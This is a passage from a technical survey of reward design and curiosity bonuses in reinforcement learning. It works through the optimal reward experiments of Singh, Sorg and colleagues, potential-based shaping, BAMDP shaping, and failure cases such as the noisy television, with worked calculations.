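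In their 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues call the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. They argue that the distinction depends on how directly a behaviour leads to fitness. But drinking usually comes several steps before a meal, while opening a box comes just one step before, so by their criterion opening boxes should be the more extrinsic of the two.

Their best reply is the step condition. For 10,000 steps, the agent opens empty boxes, and someone who watched only this half of its life might be reminded of Harlow's monkeys and their latches. The benefit comes much later, when the agent already has the skill it needs. This is a good model of play as practice for adult life, but a weaker model of curiosity. Their later foraging experiment comes closer to curiosity by rewarding actions the agent has not taken recently.

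### Evolving the reward

Brute-force search becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with genetic programming, which starts with a population of small programs and breeds new ones from those that score best. Each program computed a reward from the agent's state, and its score was the average fitness of agents that learned from that reward in Hungry-Thirsty worlds. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, describe this as a more sophisticated way to do their own search.

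When the programs had only hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward beat the best of the original 3,240 rewards. Niekum attributes this to the programs being able to adjust the reward more finely, since they were not restricted to a fixed list of values. When he added the agent's position as an input, progress was slower until about the tenth generation, but the final reward was slightly better.

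His next test bears on the objection about chosen features. He added two or four useless inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4, and progress slowed relatively little. So evolution could find a good reward even when no one specified which inputs mattered. But a person had still put hunger and thirst among a handful of inputs, and picking them out there is much easier than finding them in raw images. Later methods that learn rewards with neural networks try to remove this dependence on hand-chosen inputs.

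Other researchers had already used evolution to search for rewards, but with different aims. In 2008, Elfwing and colleagues evolved shaping rewards together with the settings of the learning algorithm. A shaping reward here means an extra reward designed to speed up learning without changing which policies are best. Eric Wiewiora had shown in 2003 that adding one is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates, and its influence fades as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues point out that this fading could be a serious drawback in the step condition, where a shaping reward for opening boxes would have to keep its influence through 10,000 steps without food. The rewards in their search are permanent, so the agent has a reason to keep opening boxes throughout its life.

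Also in 2008, Uchibe and Doya evolved intrinsic rewards for agents that maximised them within constraints set by extrinsic rewards. Someone still has to specify the extrinsic rewards in advance, whereas the search in Boxes had to find the reward for eating as well as for opening boxes.

In a fuller study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) say that searching for a reward may be particularly useful when the agent may face many different environments, when the environment changes during its life, or when its life is short. W. Langdon, who catalogued the paper in a bibliography of genetic programming, notes that the improvement was statistically significant but seemed slight when the world stayed the same. It was larger when the world changed or the agents had short lives.

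## Which limits of an agent a different reward can offset

Suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10 and food in cell 10. It can step left or right, and a step into the end wall leaves it where it is. Before each step, it looks two moves ahead and chooses the move that leads to more reward, or picks at random if the two are equal. If food is its only reward, the two moves are equal until it reaches cell 8, so it moves at random until then.

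A short calculation gives the average length of this walk. Let e_i be the average number of steps the agent takes to get from cell i to cell i + 1. In cell 0, half of its steps hit the wall, so e_0 = 2. In any later cell, half of its steps go right at once. The other half go left, and then it has to get back to cell i and try again:

e_i = 1 + ½ (e_{i−1} + e_i), which gives e_i = e_{i−1} + 2 = 2(i + 1)

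The average time to reach cell n is therefore 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1). For cell 8 this is 72 steps. Two more steps take the agent to the food, for a total of 74.

If the agent also gets a small reward for entering a cell it has not visited recently, it walks straight to the food in 10 steps, because only the cell to its right is ever new. The bonus contains no information about where the food is. In a corridor ten times as long, the agent would need 100 steps with the bonus and 9,704 without it.

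The saving depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a planning depth of d moves, the agent without the bonus needs (10 − d)(11 − d) + d steps:

| Planning depth | Steps, food reward only | Steps with the bonus | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 1 | 91 | 10 | 81 |
| 2 | 74 | 10 | 64 |
| 5 | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| 8 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At depth 0 the agent moves at random whatever its reward is, so the bonus can't help. At depth 10 it doesn't need the bonus because it can plan the whole route from the start.

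### Planning depth

Sorg and colleagues found a similar pattern in the first of five experiments in their 2010 paper, which contains the table of six agents. The agent lives in a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. One corridor has a worm at its right-hand end. When the agent eats the worm, a new one immediately appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten per step.

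The agent can see the worm from anywhere. The longest trip, from the end of the top corridor to the end of the bottom one, takes six moves. Eating is the seventh step, and the reward arrives one step later, when the agent is no longer hungry. The agent therefore has to plan eight steps ahead to foresee the reward for eating from every position.

It plans with a model that it builds by counting. If it has tried an action in some state ten times and ended up in a particular next state seven times, the model gives that outcome a probability of 0.7. The model assumes that an untried action changes nothing. The candidate rewards have two terms:

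r(s, a) = β_F φ_F(s) + β_c (1 − 1/c(s, a))

Here φ_F is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and c(s, a) is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. The second term, the inverse-recency bonus, is 0 if the agent last took the action in that state one step ago, 0.5 if two steps ago and 0.9 if ten. Unlike many exploration bonuses, it doesn't fade as the agent gains experience, which suits a world where the food keeps moving.

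For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights and averaged the agent's performance over 200 runs of 200,000 steps. The best reward did no better than the fitness-based one at depth 0 and at depths of 8 and above. It helped at the depths in between, where the agent sometimes did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the fitness-based reward.

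They expect this pattern to hold for other limits too, with the largest gain at some intermediate level. Part of this is arithmetic, because a gain that is zero at both ends and positive somewhere must peak in between. The peak can lie close to one end, as in the corridor, where it is at depth 1 and the agent can hardly plan at all. Of the five experiments, only this one varied a limit all the way from a random agent to an effectively unlimited one.

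Chess programs have long compensated for short planning by estimating the value of the last position in each line of play they examine. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) compares this method with changing the reward. In the corridor, a designer could give each cell a score L(s), higher for cells nearer the food, and add the score of the final cell to the value of each two-move plan. If L(s) equals the best return available from that cell onwards, the agent makes the same choices as it would with unlimited planning, and no reward can do better.

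Any such score can also be turned into a reward by adding γL(s′) − L(s) to each step, a method called potential-based shaping. Over a plan of H steps, all the intermediate terms cancel:

Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γ^t [γL(s_{t+1}) − L(s_t)] = γ^H L(s_H) − L(s_0)

Every plan starts from the same state, so L(s_0) doesn't affect the choice of plan. Only the score of the final state matters, as in the chess programs.

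A general reward can do more than an end score, because it can distinguish two plans that end in the same place by what happens along the way. This helps when the agent makes errors in the middle of its plans. Sorg and colleagues tested this in five-by-five mazes with eight pits, using planners that estimate an action's value from a few simulated outcomes. The learned rewards outperformed the learned end scores and brought the agents close to optimal behaviour at every depth tested.

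So short planning alone is not a strong reason to change the reward if the designer knows good end scores, but often the designer doesn't. In the worm world, good end scores depend on the distance to the worm, while the inverse-recency bonus needs only a record of the agent's own actions.

### Food the agent cannot see

The second experiment uses the same grid, but the agent can see the worm only when it is in the same cell. The agent now plans without a depth limit. Its weakness is that its state consists only of its location, its hunger and whether a worm is present, so it cannot tell which corridors it has just found empty. Sorg and colleagues compared four agents:

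| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 8.7 |

The agent with the fitness-based reward does far worse than one that acts at random. Suppose it finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor. Its model now predicts that stepping into that cell leads to a worm. The agent eats, steps out and steps back in, but the new worm is in another corridor. After one success in two tries, the model's estimated chance of a worm is one half. Two more failures lower it to a third, then a quarter.

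The estimate keeps falling but never reaches zero, and the agent has never found food anywhere else, so going back to the same cell still looks like the best plan. The new worm stays in its own corridor until the agent eats it, so the agent can wait indefinitely. Singh and colleagues say that the model "hallucinates" food. A random agent has no such expectations, so it eventually wanders into the right corridor.

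The best reward has a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the inverse-recency bonus. If the agent steps in and out of one cell, it repeats each action every two steps and earns a bonus of about 0.49 per step. A tour of all three corridor ends takes 16 moves and earns about 0.93 per step. The difference of 0.43 per step is almost three times the reward for a meal, which is enough to overcome the false expectation of food. The reward for eating still matters, because without it the agent would eat a worm only as part of exploring.

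The fourth agent remembers which corridor ends it has checked since its last meal. After a meal in the top or bottom corridor, the nearest other end is five moves away. The next meal takes 6 steps if the worm is there and 11 if it is in the remaining corridor, for an average of 8.5. After a meal in the middle corridor, the next takes 6 or 12 steps, for an average of 9. Meals are equally common in the three corridors, so the overall average is about 8.67 steps per worm, or 0.1154 worms per step, which agrees with the simulation. The agent with the best reward thus eats about 65% as many worms as is possible with perfect memory.

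Singh and colleagues' 2010 article reports results for the same setting with lives of 10,000 steps. The agent ate 1.09 worms per life with the fitness-based reward, 60.5 when acting at random and 408.7 with the best reward. The result for the fitness-based reward fits the account of the trap, in which the agent eats about once and then gets stuck. The best reward's result equals 0.041 worms per step, well below 0.0745, perhaps because learning takes up a larger share of a short life.

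However, the comparison with the fitness-based reward exaggerates the benefit. This agent always takes the action its model rates highest, whereas the Q-learning agents in Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes took occasional random steps. A few random steps might have freed it from the trap, but the experiment did not test this. The random agent is a more informative baseline, and the agent with the best reward does about 12 times as well.

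The bonus also gives the agent a kind of memory, because computing it requires a record of when the agent last took each action in each state. This record is not part of the state the agent plans with. A designer could instead add memory to the state, as in the fourth agent, but Sorg points out that representing such beliefs often takes many more states than the original number. The bonus may therefore be a substitute that requires less computation.

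Potential-based shaping wouldn't help here. Its terms cancel in any model, even a wrong one, so an agent that plans without a depth limit would still choose the same actions and stay in the trap.

### Places the agent models badly

In the third and fourth experiments, the agent can see the food and plan without a depth limit, but its model cannot correctly represent one part of the world. The model predicts the agent's location, the food's location and the agent's hunger separately, and each prediction uses only some of the available information.

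In the Dark Room world, the worm alternates between the top-right and bottom-right corners. Two cells in the middle form a dark room, and the agent cannot tell them apart. Moving from one dark cell to the other changes nothing the agent can observe, so under its model the move has no value. But the model also predicts that the agent will sometimes come out on the other side. So with the fitness-based reward, the agent repeatedly enters and leaves on the same side, even though it could take a longer route around the room.

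In the Windy world, a fan in the bottom-middle cell blows away from the worm. From this cell, 95% of the agent's moves fail and leave it further from the worm. The agent's model doesn't use the worm's position to predict the agent's next location, so the agent cannot learn that the wind always blows away from the worm. With the fitness-based reward, the agent keeps trying to cross this cell, although walking around it would be faster.

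The candidate rewards now include a term for model error. The error for an outcome is 1 minus the probability the model gave it if the outcome occurs, and the negative of that probability if it doesn't. The agent keeps a running average of these errors for each prediction, squares the averages and takes the mean over the three parts of the model.

Averaging the model's prediction errors before squaring them distinguishes a wrong model from randomness in the world. If a move succeeds nine times in ten and the model predicts this rate correctly, the error is +0.1 for each success and −0.9 for each failure, which averages to zero. This matters because one ordinary move in ten goes astray in both worlds. At the fan, the errors keep the same sign for as long as the worm stays in place, so they do not cancel.

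A new agent has a poor model of everything, so a penalty for model error could discourage it from learning. A third term therefore rewards actions the agent has rarely tried, and fades with repetition. The table gives the weights and the number of worms eaten per step:

| Reward | Eating | Model error | Rarely tried | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
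| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the difficult cells | – | – | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Both searches put a heavy penalty on model error. Some curiosity bonuses instead reward an agent for visiting places it predicts badly, which makes sense if the visits improve its model. In the Dark Room, no amount of experience can help, because the model cannot represent which dark cell the agent is in.

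Sorg and colleagues also swapped the rewards between the two worlds. The Dark Room reward did about 3% worse in the Windy world than that world's own reward, and the Windy reward did no worse in the Dark Room than the Dark Room's own. Rounding the weights made almost no difference, so these rewards do not depend on finely tuned weights.

The two worlds are very similar, though, since each has one area that the agent models badly and an open route around it. If the only way to the worm led through the dark room, the same penalty could keep the agent away from its food. The agent in the last row also avoids the difficult cells, so its score may not be the best possible. Sorg thinks an unlimited agent would probably walk through the dark room.

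Similar penalties are now common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the general form as r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where u measures the model's uncertainty and λ scales the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the agent from relying on moves that earn high reward only in its model.

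In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), a walking robot's policy trained with too little of this penalty looked good in the learned model but failed badly under the real dynamics. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that a policy trained without the penalty did nothing useful. But the penalty alone did not make the policy safe, and a separate filter that used the same kind of uncertainty to restrict the policy's actions worked better.

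The parallel is only partial. More data would reduce the uncertainty in offline learning, which comes mainly from a lack of data, but the Dark Room agent's model stays wrong no matter how long the agent lives.

### A learner with a coarse value function

In their fifth experiment, Sorg and colleagues use Acrobot, an existing standard test problem. Acrobot is a two-part arm that hangs from a fixed joint, with a motor only at the joint between the two parts. The agent has to swing the arm until its tip rises above a line. Fitness is minus the total number of steps the agent needs to do this 50 times, so learning quickly matters in this experiment, unlike in the other four.

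The agent uses Q-learning. Because the arm's angles and speeds vary continuously, the agent cannot keep a separate value for every state, so it approximates the values with 48 overlapping grids that divide each angle and speed into k intervals. The best k is not obvious in advance, because a small k makes the agent treat very different positions as the same, while a large k makes it learn less about one position from its experience of another.

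The fitness-based reward is −1 per step. The alternatives also depend on the height h of the tip, which ranges from −1 to 1, with the goal at 0.5. The best reward was approximately −0.1 + h at every resolution k. It improved performance in all cases except k = 2, where the value function was too crude to use the height. In many cases, changing the reward helped more than choosing a better resolution.

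This reward could fail with a different body. It is positive whenever the tip is above 0.1, so an agent that could hold the tip at 0.4 would earn 0.3 on every step and have no reason to finish. The Hungry-Thirsty agents that stayed beside the water behaved similarly. Here the reward worked, presumably because the arm is hard to hold in such a position.

Unlike the bonuses in the foraging worlds, the height term directly indicates which way the agent should go, and others had already used height as a reward for Acrobot. The result is therefore good evidence that a different reward can help a learner with a coarse value function, but weaker evidence that a designer can find such a reward without already knowing what counts as progress.

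### Larger agents

In all five experiments, the designers chose reward terms to offset a weakness they already knew the agent had. Sorg recommends this method, in which designers work out how the agent's limits interact with its environment and then design rewards to compensate. The searches set only two or three weights, so the doubt about hand-picked features in Boxes applies here too.

A designer who understands the weakness could sometimes remove it, for example by giving the agent a sensor that distinguishes the two dark cells. Changing the reward is more attractive when a repair would take too much computation. The experiments also isolate one main weakness at a time, but a large agent may have a short planning horizon, a poor memory and a faulty model at once. A reward term that offsets one of these could make another worse. For instance, a strong bonus for novelty might send an agent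 into the places it models worst.

*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) tested a larger agent on 25 Atari games. Its planner simulated 100 possible futures, each 100 frames long, before choosing an action. A neural network computed a reward bonus from the last four screen images, so no one had to choose features such as recency or height. The bonus significantly improved the score on 18 games and raised it more than tenfold on four of them.

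Guo and colleagues left out games such as Pong and Boxing, in which the planner already achieved the highest possible score, so every game they tested had room for improvement. The learned bonus gave a significant gain in 18 games but not in the other seven, which included Assault and Video Pinball.

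## What curiosity bonuses pay for, and when they mislead

Novelty bonuses helped the foraging agents because those agents could not work out the value of exploring. We can calculate that value exactly for a simple choice between two slot-machine arms. The safe arm pays 0.6 on every pull. The other arm is untried and equally likely to pay 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull. The agent has ten pulls, and its fitness is the total payout.

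A one-step agent picks the arm with the higher expected payout on the next pull. The safe arm pays 0.6 and the unknown arm's expected payout is 0.5, so the agent pulls the safe arm all ten times, earns 6 and never finds out what the unknown arm pays.

A Bayesian planner keeps a probability for each possible world, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and accounts for how what it learns now will change its later choices. If it tries the unknown arm first, it expects 0.5 from that pull. It then knows which arm is better, so it will earn 1 per pull if the unknown arm yields 1 and 0.6 if it doesn't, or 0.8 on average. Its expected total is 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7. Compared with always pulling the known arm, the trial loses an expected 0.1 on the first pull and gains an expected 0.2 on each of the nine later ones. With n pulls left, the expected gain from a trial is 0.2(n − 1) − 0.1,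 which is positive for two or more pulls and negative for one.

The one-step agent will try the unknown arm if it gets a bonus of more than 0.1 for pulling it. If the arm yields 0, the bonus must then fall below 0.6, or the agent will keep pulling it. And if the agent has only one pull left, the bonus makes it lose 0.1 on average, because it has no time to use what it learns.

Sorg derived a bonus for agents that track such probabilities but lack the computing power to plan with them. The bonus is proportional to the variance of the agent's beliefs, and he proved that it leads to efficient exploration. In the two-armed example, the variance of the unknown payout is 0.25 before the first pull and 0 afterwards. A weight just above 0.4 would be enough to make the agent try the arm, and the bonus would vanish after one pull. The bonus would still mislead an agent with only one pull left.

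The Bayesian planner already counts the later benefit of a trial, so a curiosity bonus could only make it explore too much. The bonus is useful to a simpler agent that leaves this benefit out of its calculation.

### Learning as a decision about knowledge

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend this reasoning to agents that move around. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, an idea from the 1950s. Its state consists of the agent's physical state s, such as its location, and the agent's history h, which contains everything it has observed so far. Each action can change both. The probability of each outcome is an average over the environments still possible given h.

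In this larger process, a learning algorithm such as Q-learning is a policy, and the best policy explores exactly when doing so raises its expected return. Lidayan and colleagues score a learning algorithm by the return it earns while it learns, averaged over environments. This is close to the fitness measure in the optimal reward problem, except that they discount later rewards.

Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives it a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush gives 150 per step in one world out of ten and nothing in the others. Each move between the plants subtracts 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 21 / 0.05 = 420, while going to the bush, taking one bite and coming back if there is no food is worth about 600. With a discount factor of 0.8, the two plans are worth 105 and about 100.5, so the caterpillar should stay on the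 weed because, like the gambler with one pull left, it values the future too little for exploring to be worthwhile.

A simpler caterpillar chooses the best fixed policy given its current beliefs, as though it would never learn anything more. Lidayan and colleagues call this a certainty-equivalent agent and use it as a model of common methods, including Q-learning. A fixed policy gives one action for each plant, so at the bush the caterpillar must either always stay or always leave, whatever the first bite was like. Moving to the bush for good is worth only 280, so this caterpillar stays on the weed for life. Real Q-learning agents usually take some random steps, which might lead them to the bush.

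If V\*(s, h) is the return that the best possible learner expects from state s with history h, and h₀ is its history at the start, then

V\*(s, h) = [V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)] + V\*(s, h₀)

The term in brackets is the value of information, or how much more the agent expects to earn because of what it has observed. The last term is the value of opportunity, or what the physical state would be worth to the agent if it had only its starting beliefs. Facts the agent gains from watching television have zero value of information if they cannot help it earn more.

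The equation is true by definition, and the value of information in it can be negative. Suppose the gambler has tried the unknown arm and has nine pulls left. With only its starting beliefs, the gambler would expect 0.5 + 8 × 0.8 = 6.9 from them. If the arm paid 1, the gambler now expects 9, so the information is worth 2.1. If the arm paid 0, the gambler expects 5.4, so the information is worth −1.5, even though knowing that the arm pays nothing saves a pull. The value therefore depends on both how useful the information is and how good the news is. Averaged over the two outcomes, it is 0.3, which is what the gambler gains by not having to use one of the nine pulls to test the arm.

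Lidayan and colleagues use the two terms to explain what different bonuses do. Curiosity bonuses make up for a certainty-equivalent agent's underestimate of the value of information. Other bonuses correct a poor first guess about the value of opportunity. For instance, a reward for getting closer to a visible goal makes the agent value places near the goal from the start, though it adds no new information about the world. A penalty for surprise makes the agent value unpredictable places less. This may keep a driverless taxi away from erratic drivers, but if the penalty also applies to changing advertisements, the taxi will take needless detours around Times Square.

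### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

An agent can exploit even a bonus that encourages useful behaviour. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated bicycle whose rider earned a bonus for moving towards a goal. The rider learned to ride in small circles, earning the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. A football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

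Potential-based shaping, which can turn a planner's end scores into rewards, also prevents this kind of exploit. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999. If Φ(s) is the score, or potential, that the designer gives to state s, the bonus for a step from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the three-cell corridor, let γ be 0.9 and let Φ be 0 in the left-hand cell and 1 in the middle. The agent earns 0.9 for stepping from left to middle and −1 for stepping back. The second reward comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9 and the round trip earns nothing in total.

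The intermediate potentials cancel on any path, whatever its length. If the agent's life never ends and the potentials are bounded, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s_0), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping changes Q\*(s, a), the best return available after action a in state s, to Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). This subtracts the same amount from every action's value in that state, so the best action doesn't change.

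Eric Wiewiora's 2003 result, that such shaping is equivalent to different starting estimates in Q-learning, follows from similar algebra. Suppose agent A gets the shaping bonus and starts with every estimate at 0. Agent B gets no bonus, but its estimates start at Φ(s). Both have the same experiences. At first, B's estimates are higher than A's by Φ(s). As long as this remains true, the corrections that the two agents make after a step, before multiplying by the learning rate, are:

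A: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b Q_A(s′, b) − Q_A(s, a)

B: r + γ max_b [Q_A(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q_A(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, so the difference between the estimates never changes. The difference is also the same for all actions in a state, so the two agents always rank the actions the same way. A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually replaces it. The ideal first guess would be the optimal value function, but a designer who knew that function would already have solved the problem.

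The guarantee that a bonus leaves the agent's best policy unchanged is a drawback when the agent's limits are permanent. Suppose a dead slot-machine arm has a 2% chance on each pull of turning into an arm that always pays 1, but the agent assumes that payouts never change. After seeing a 0, it will pull the safe arm, which pays 0.6, forever. If it retried the dead arm every 20 pulls, it would fail about twice on average, losing a total of 1.2, and then gain 0.4 on every later pull. For the agent to retry, the reward must make retrying look better than the safe arm by the agent's own calculation. A bonus with this guarantee cannot do that, however large it is.

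Sorg describes an early solution from 1990, when Richard Sutton built an agent whose model assumed a fixed world, placed it in a changing world, and rewarded it for actions it had not taken recently. This bonus did change which policy was best under the agent's reward. The inverse-recency bonus in the foraging experiments had the same purpose.

A potential can have a lasting effect on short-sighted planners because it acts as a score for the last state they look ahead to. But more general rewards did better in the mazes with pits. Sorg's thesis reports the same advantage for several kinds of planner in environments that include Othello, which has about 10²⁸ states. He concludes that the best reward for an agent is not always potential-based.

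### Potentials that depend on knowledge

A potential that depends only on the physical state cannot help the gambler at all. The gambler is always in the same physical state, so the bonus is the same for both arms. Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the history as well:

F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

For the gambler, suppose the potential Φ is 0 until it has tried the unknown arm, 0.2 afterward, and 0 again after the last pull, with no discounting. With at least two pulls left, trying the arm for the first time earns a bonus of 0.2, which is enough to make the one-step agent try it. Trying it again earns no further bonus. A first trial on the last pull earns no bonus because the potential returns to 0. The one-step agent therefore makes the same choices as the Bayesian planner. The bonus doesn't change the planner's choices, because the planner counts rewards over the whole life, and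 the bonuses add up to zero over that time.

Lidayan and colleagues prove two results about such bonuses. One applies to meta-learning, in which an outer learner searches for a good learning algorithm, much as evolution searches for a good reward. Only the outer learner receives the bonus. If the bonus has the potential-based form, the algorithm that is best with the bonus is also best without it. Conversely, if a bonus differs from this form by Δ at some step, they can construct a world in which one action is better by Δ/2 in real reward but the bonus makes the agent choose another.

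They also bound the harm to an algorithm that is optimal only over the next k steps. With a discount factor γ, a potential no larger than Φ_max and rewards no larger than R_max in size, its loss compared with the best algorithm is at most

2γᵏ (Φ_max + R_max γ / (1 − γ))

If γ is 0.9 and both maximums are 1, the largest possible loss is 20. The bound is about 0.1 for an algorithm that looks 50 steps ahead, but 16.2 for one that looks two steps ahead. So the bound guarantees little for short-sighted agents, which have the most to gain from a bonus.

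The other result applies to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises the same task over many episodes. It requires a potential that has an upper limit and never falls during training, such as the number of different states the agent has visited in a finite world. Over an episode, the bonuses add up to little more than the rise in potential. Because the potential cannot rise forever, eventually no policy can gain more than a tiny amount from the bonuses. From then on, the policy that collects the most reward with the bonuses is nearly the best without them.

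This rules out a bad final policy, but it doesn't limit what the agent loses before reaching that policy, which may take a very long time. In the optimal reward problem, fitness includes those losses. The result also depends on the bonus running out, which would be a drawback in a world like the foraging one, where the food keeps moving.

Four small experiments illustrate the theory. In the first, the outer learner trained a neural network to play two-armed machines for ten pulls each. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Early in training, the network switched arms too often, so Lidayan and colleagues used a potential equal to the number of times it had pulled whichever arm gave the first reward. This reduced exploration, and the network learned faster and still reached the best strategy. When they gave the same number directly as a bonus, the network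 learned to stay with the first arm that gave a reward, even if it was the poor one. With random pulls, the poor arm would give the first reward one time in ten.

In the second experiment, only one of 100 levers gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. With γ = 0.9 and n levers tried, pulling a new lever earns 0.9 − 0.1n and pulling an old one earns −0.1n, so a new lever always earns 0.9 more. The agent tried more levers than it did with random exploration alone, but still settled on the right one. With a bonus for varied actions, it kept alternating between the right lever and others, which earned a higher total including the bonus but less real reward.

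The third used Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. The reward is −1 per step until it reaches the top. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways to use the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

| Use of distance | Result |
|---|---|
| Bonus equal to the current distance | The car climbed further early on, then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus |
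| Potential equal to the current distance | No harm to the final policy, but no help with learning |
| Potential equal to a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far | The car learned to reach the goal sooner |

They suggest that the second version failed because the car loses its bonus whenever it rolls back, which it has to do to gain speed. A record never falls, so the car can roll back without this penalty. The averages come from only ten training runs per version, and a person chose distance as the quantity to reward. The fourth experiment is about the noisy television.

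### Visit counts, prediction error and learning progress

Designers have proposed many bonuses that do not depend on a particular task. They differ in what they take as a sign that information is valuable, and each fails where that sign is misleading:

| Bonus | What it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | States the agent has rarely visited | An endless supply of new but useless states |
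| Prediction error | Outcomes the agent's model predicts badly | Noise that no model can predict |
| Learning progress | Improvement in the model's predictions | Facts that are easy to learn but useless |
| Information gain | Reduced uncertainty about the world | Useless facts, or events that keep creating new uncertainty |
| Action entropy | Varied actions | Tasks that require the agent to settle on one action |
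| Empowerment | Situations where the agent's actions have many predictable outcomes | Toys with many settings |

The best-known failure is the noisy television. Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated it in 2018 by putting a television in a simulated maze. The screen shows random images, so an agent rewarded for prediction error can keep collecting its bonus indefinitely by watching. Elsewhere in the maze, its predictions improve and the bonus shrinks. Forbes and colleagues mention a similar problem in an agent that learned to play Pokémon, a game whose bushes keep changing in appearance.

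Lidayan and colleagues built a minimal version with eight states in a row. The agent starts at one end, and the only reward is at the other. Each episode lasts eight steps, and reaching the reward takes seven. Near the start, an action called "watch TV" moves the agent at random between two neighbouring states. The agent's model predicts every other move correctly after one observation, but it mispredicts the result of watching TV half of the time. At the bonus size where agents reliably became stuck, they received a bonus of about 1 per step on average for watching TV and almost no real reward.

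The researchers then replaced this bonus with two potentials. One was the model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of moves, which the agent cannot keep raising by watching television. The other was a fixed score for how unfamiliar each state was. The agent then found the reward sooner than it did with no bonus. However, the researchers set the unfamiliarity scores by hand, at 0 for the starting state, 1 for the next three and 3 for the last four. These scores already guided the agent towards the reward, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the new bonus is safe than that the agent can find the reward on its own.

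A visit count does better when the television has only a few images, because they soon become familiar, but it fails if every image is new. In large worlds, an agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so designers need a way to decide which states are similar. Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation, which trains one network to predict the output of a second, random network for the current state. The prediction error is low for states like those the agent has already seen. Because this method uses only the current state, it can miss a surprising connection between two familiar places.

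Another remedy is to ignore whatever the agent cannot influence. The agent trains a model to infer which action led from one state to the next, and uses only the features this model needs. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, considers this an easy way to deal with noise. It should work for leaves blowing in the wind, but in the version of the problem that Lidayan and colleagues describe, the agent's own action changes the TV channel, so the features may still include the screen.

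Learning progress, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s, rewards the agent for getting better at prediction instead of for being wrong. Once a model has learned that the television is random, it cannot improve, and the bonus should stop. Whether it does depends on how the designer measures progress. Belikov gives a simple formula, the old model's error on a transition minus the new model's error on the same transition. If training on that transition moves the model's prediction a fraction α of the way towards the observed outcome, the new error is 1 − α times the old one, and the measured progress is α times the old error. The bonus would therefore still reward watching television. Measuring accuracy on a separate, fixed set of transitions, as Lidayan and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

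Even a correct measure of learning can reward the agent for learning things that don't matter. In 2006, Şimşek and Barto proposed a bonus for changes in the agent's value estimates, which ties learning more closely to the task. Sorg notes that this bonus can work well if the agent has time to explore before its performance counts. The Boxes agents had a period like this in the half of their lives without food.

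Empowerment measures how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next. In an open grid cell where four moves lead to four different cells, it is 2 bits, enough to identify one of four equally likely outcomes. Random images do not raise it, because the agent cannot control them. But a switch with a hundred settings raises it a great deal, and Belikov warns that an agent may keep flipping such a switch forever. He calls this "camping on a toy" and thinks it affects all rewards based on information. For example, every throw of a fair die provides ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats (2.58 bits) of information about how it landed.

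### Bonuses that cancel by the end of an episode

Forbes and colleagues argue that designers should convert curiosity bonuses into a form that cannot change which policy is best. The usual alternative is to shrink the bonus until the bad behaviour stops, but this also makes the bonus less useful and does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

Their basic method pays the bonus as usual until the last step of an episode and then takes it all back, with an adjustment for discounting. If F_n is the bonus at step n and the last step is N − 1, the amount added to the reward at that step is

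−Σ_{n=0}^{N−2} γ^{n+1−N} F_n

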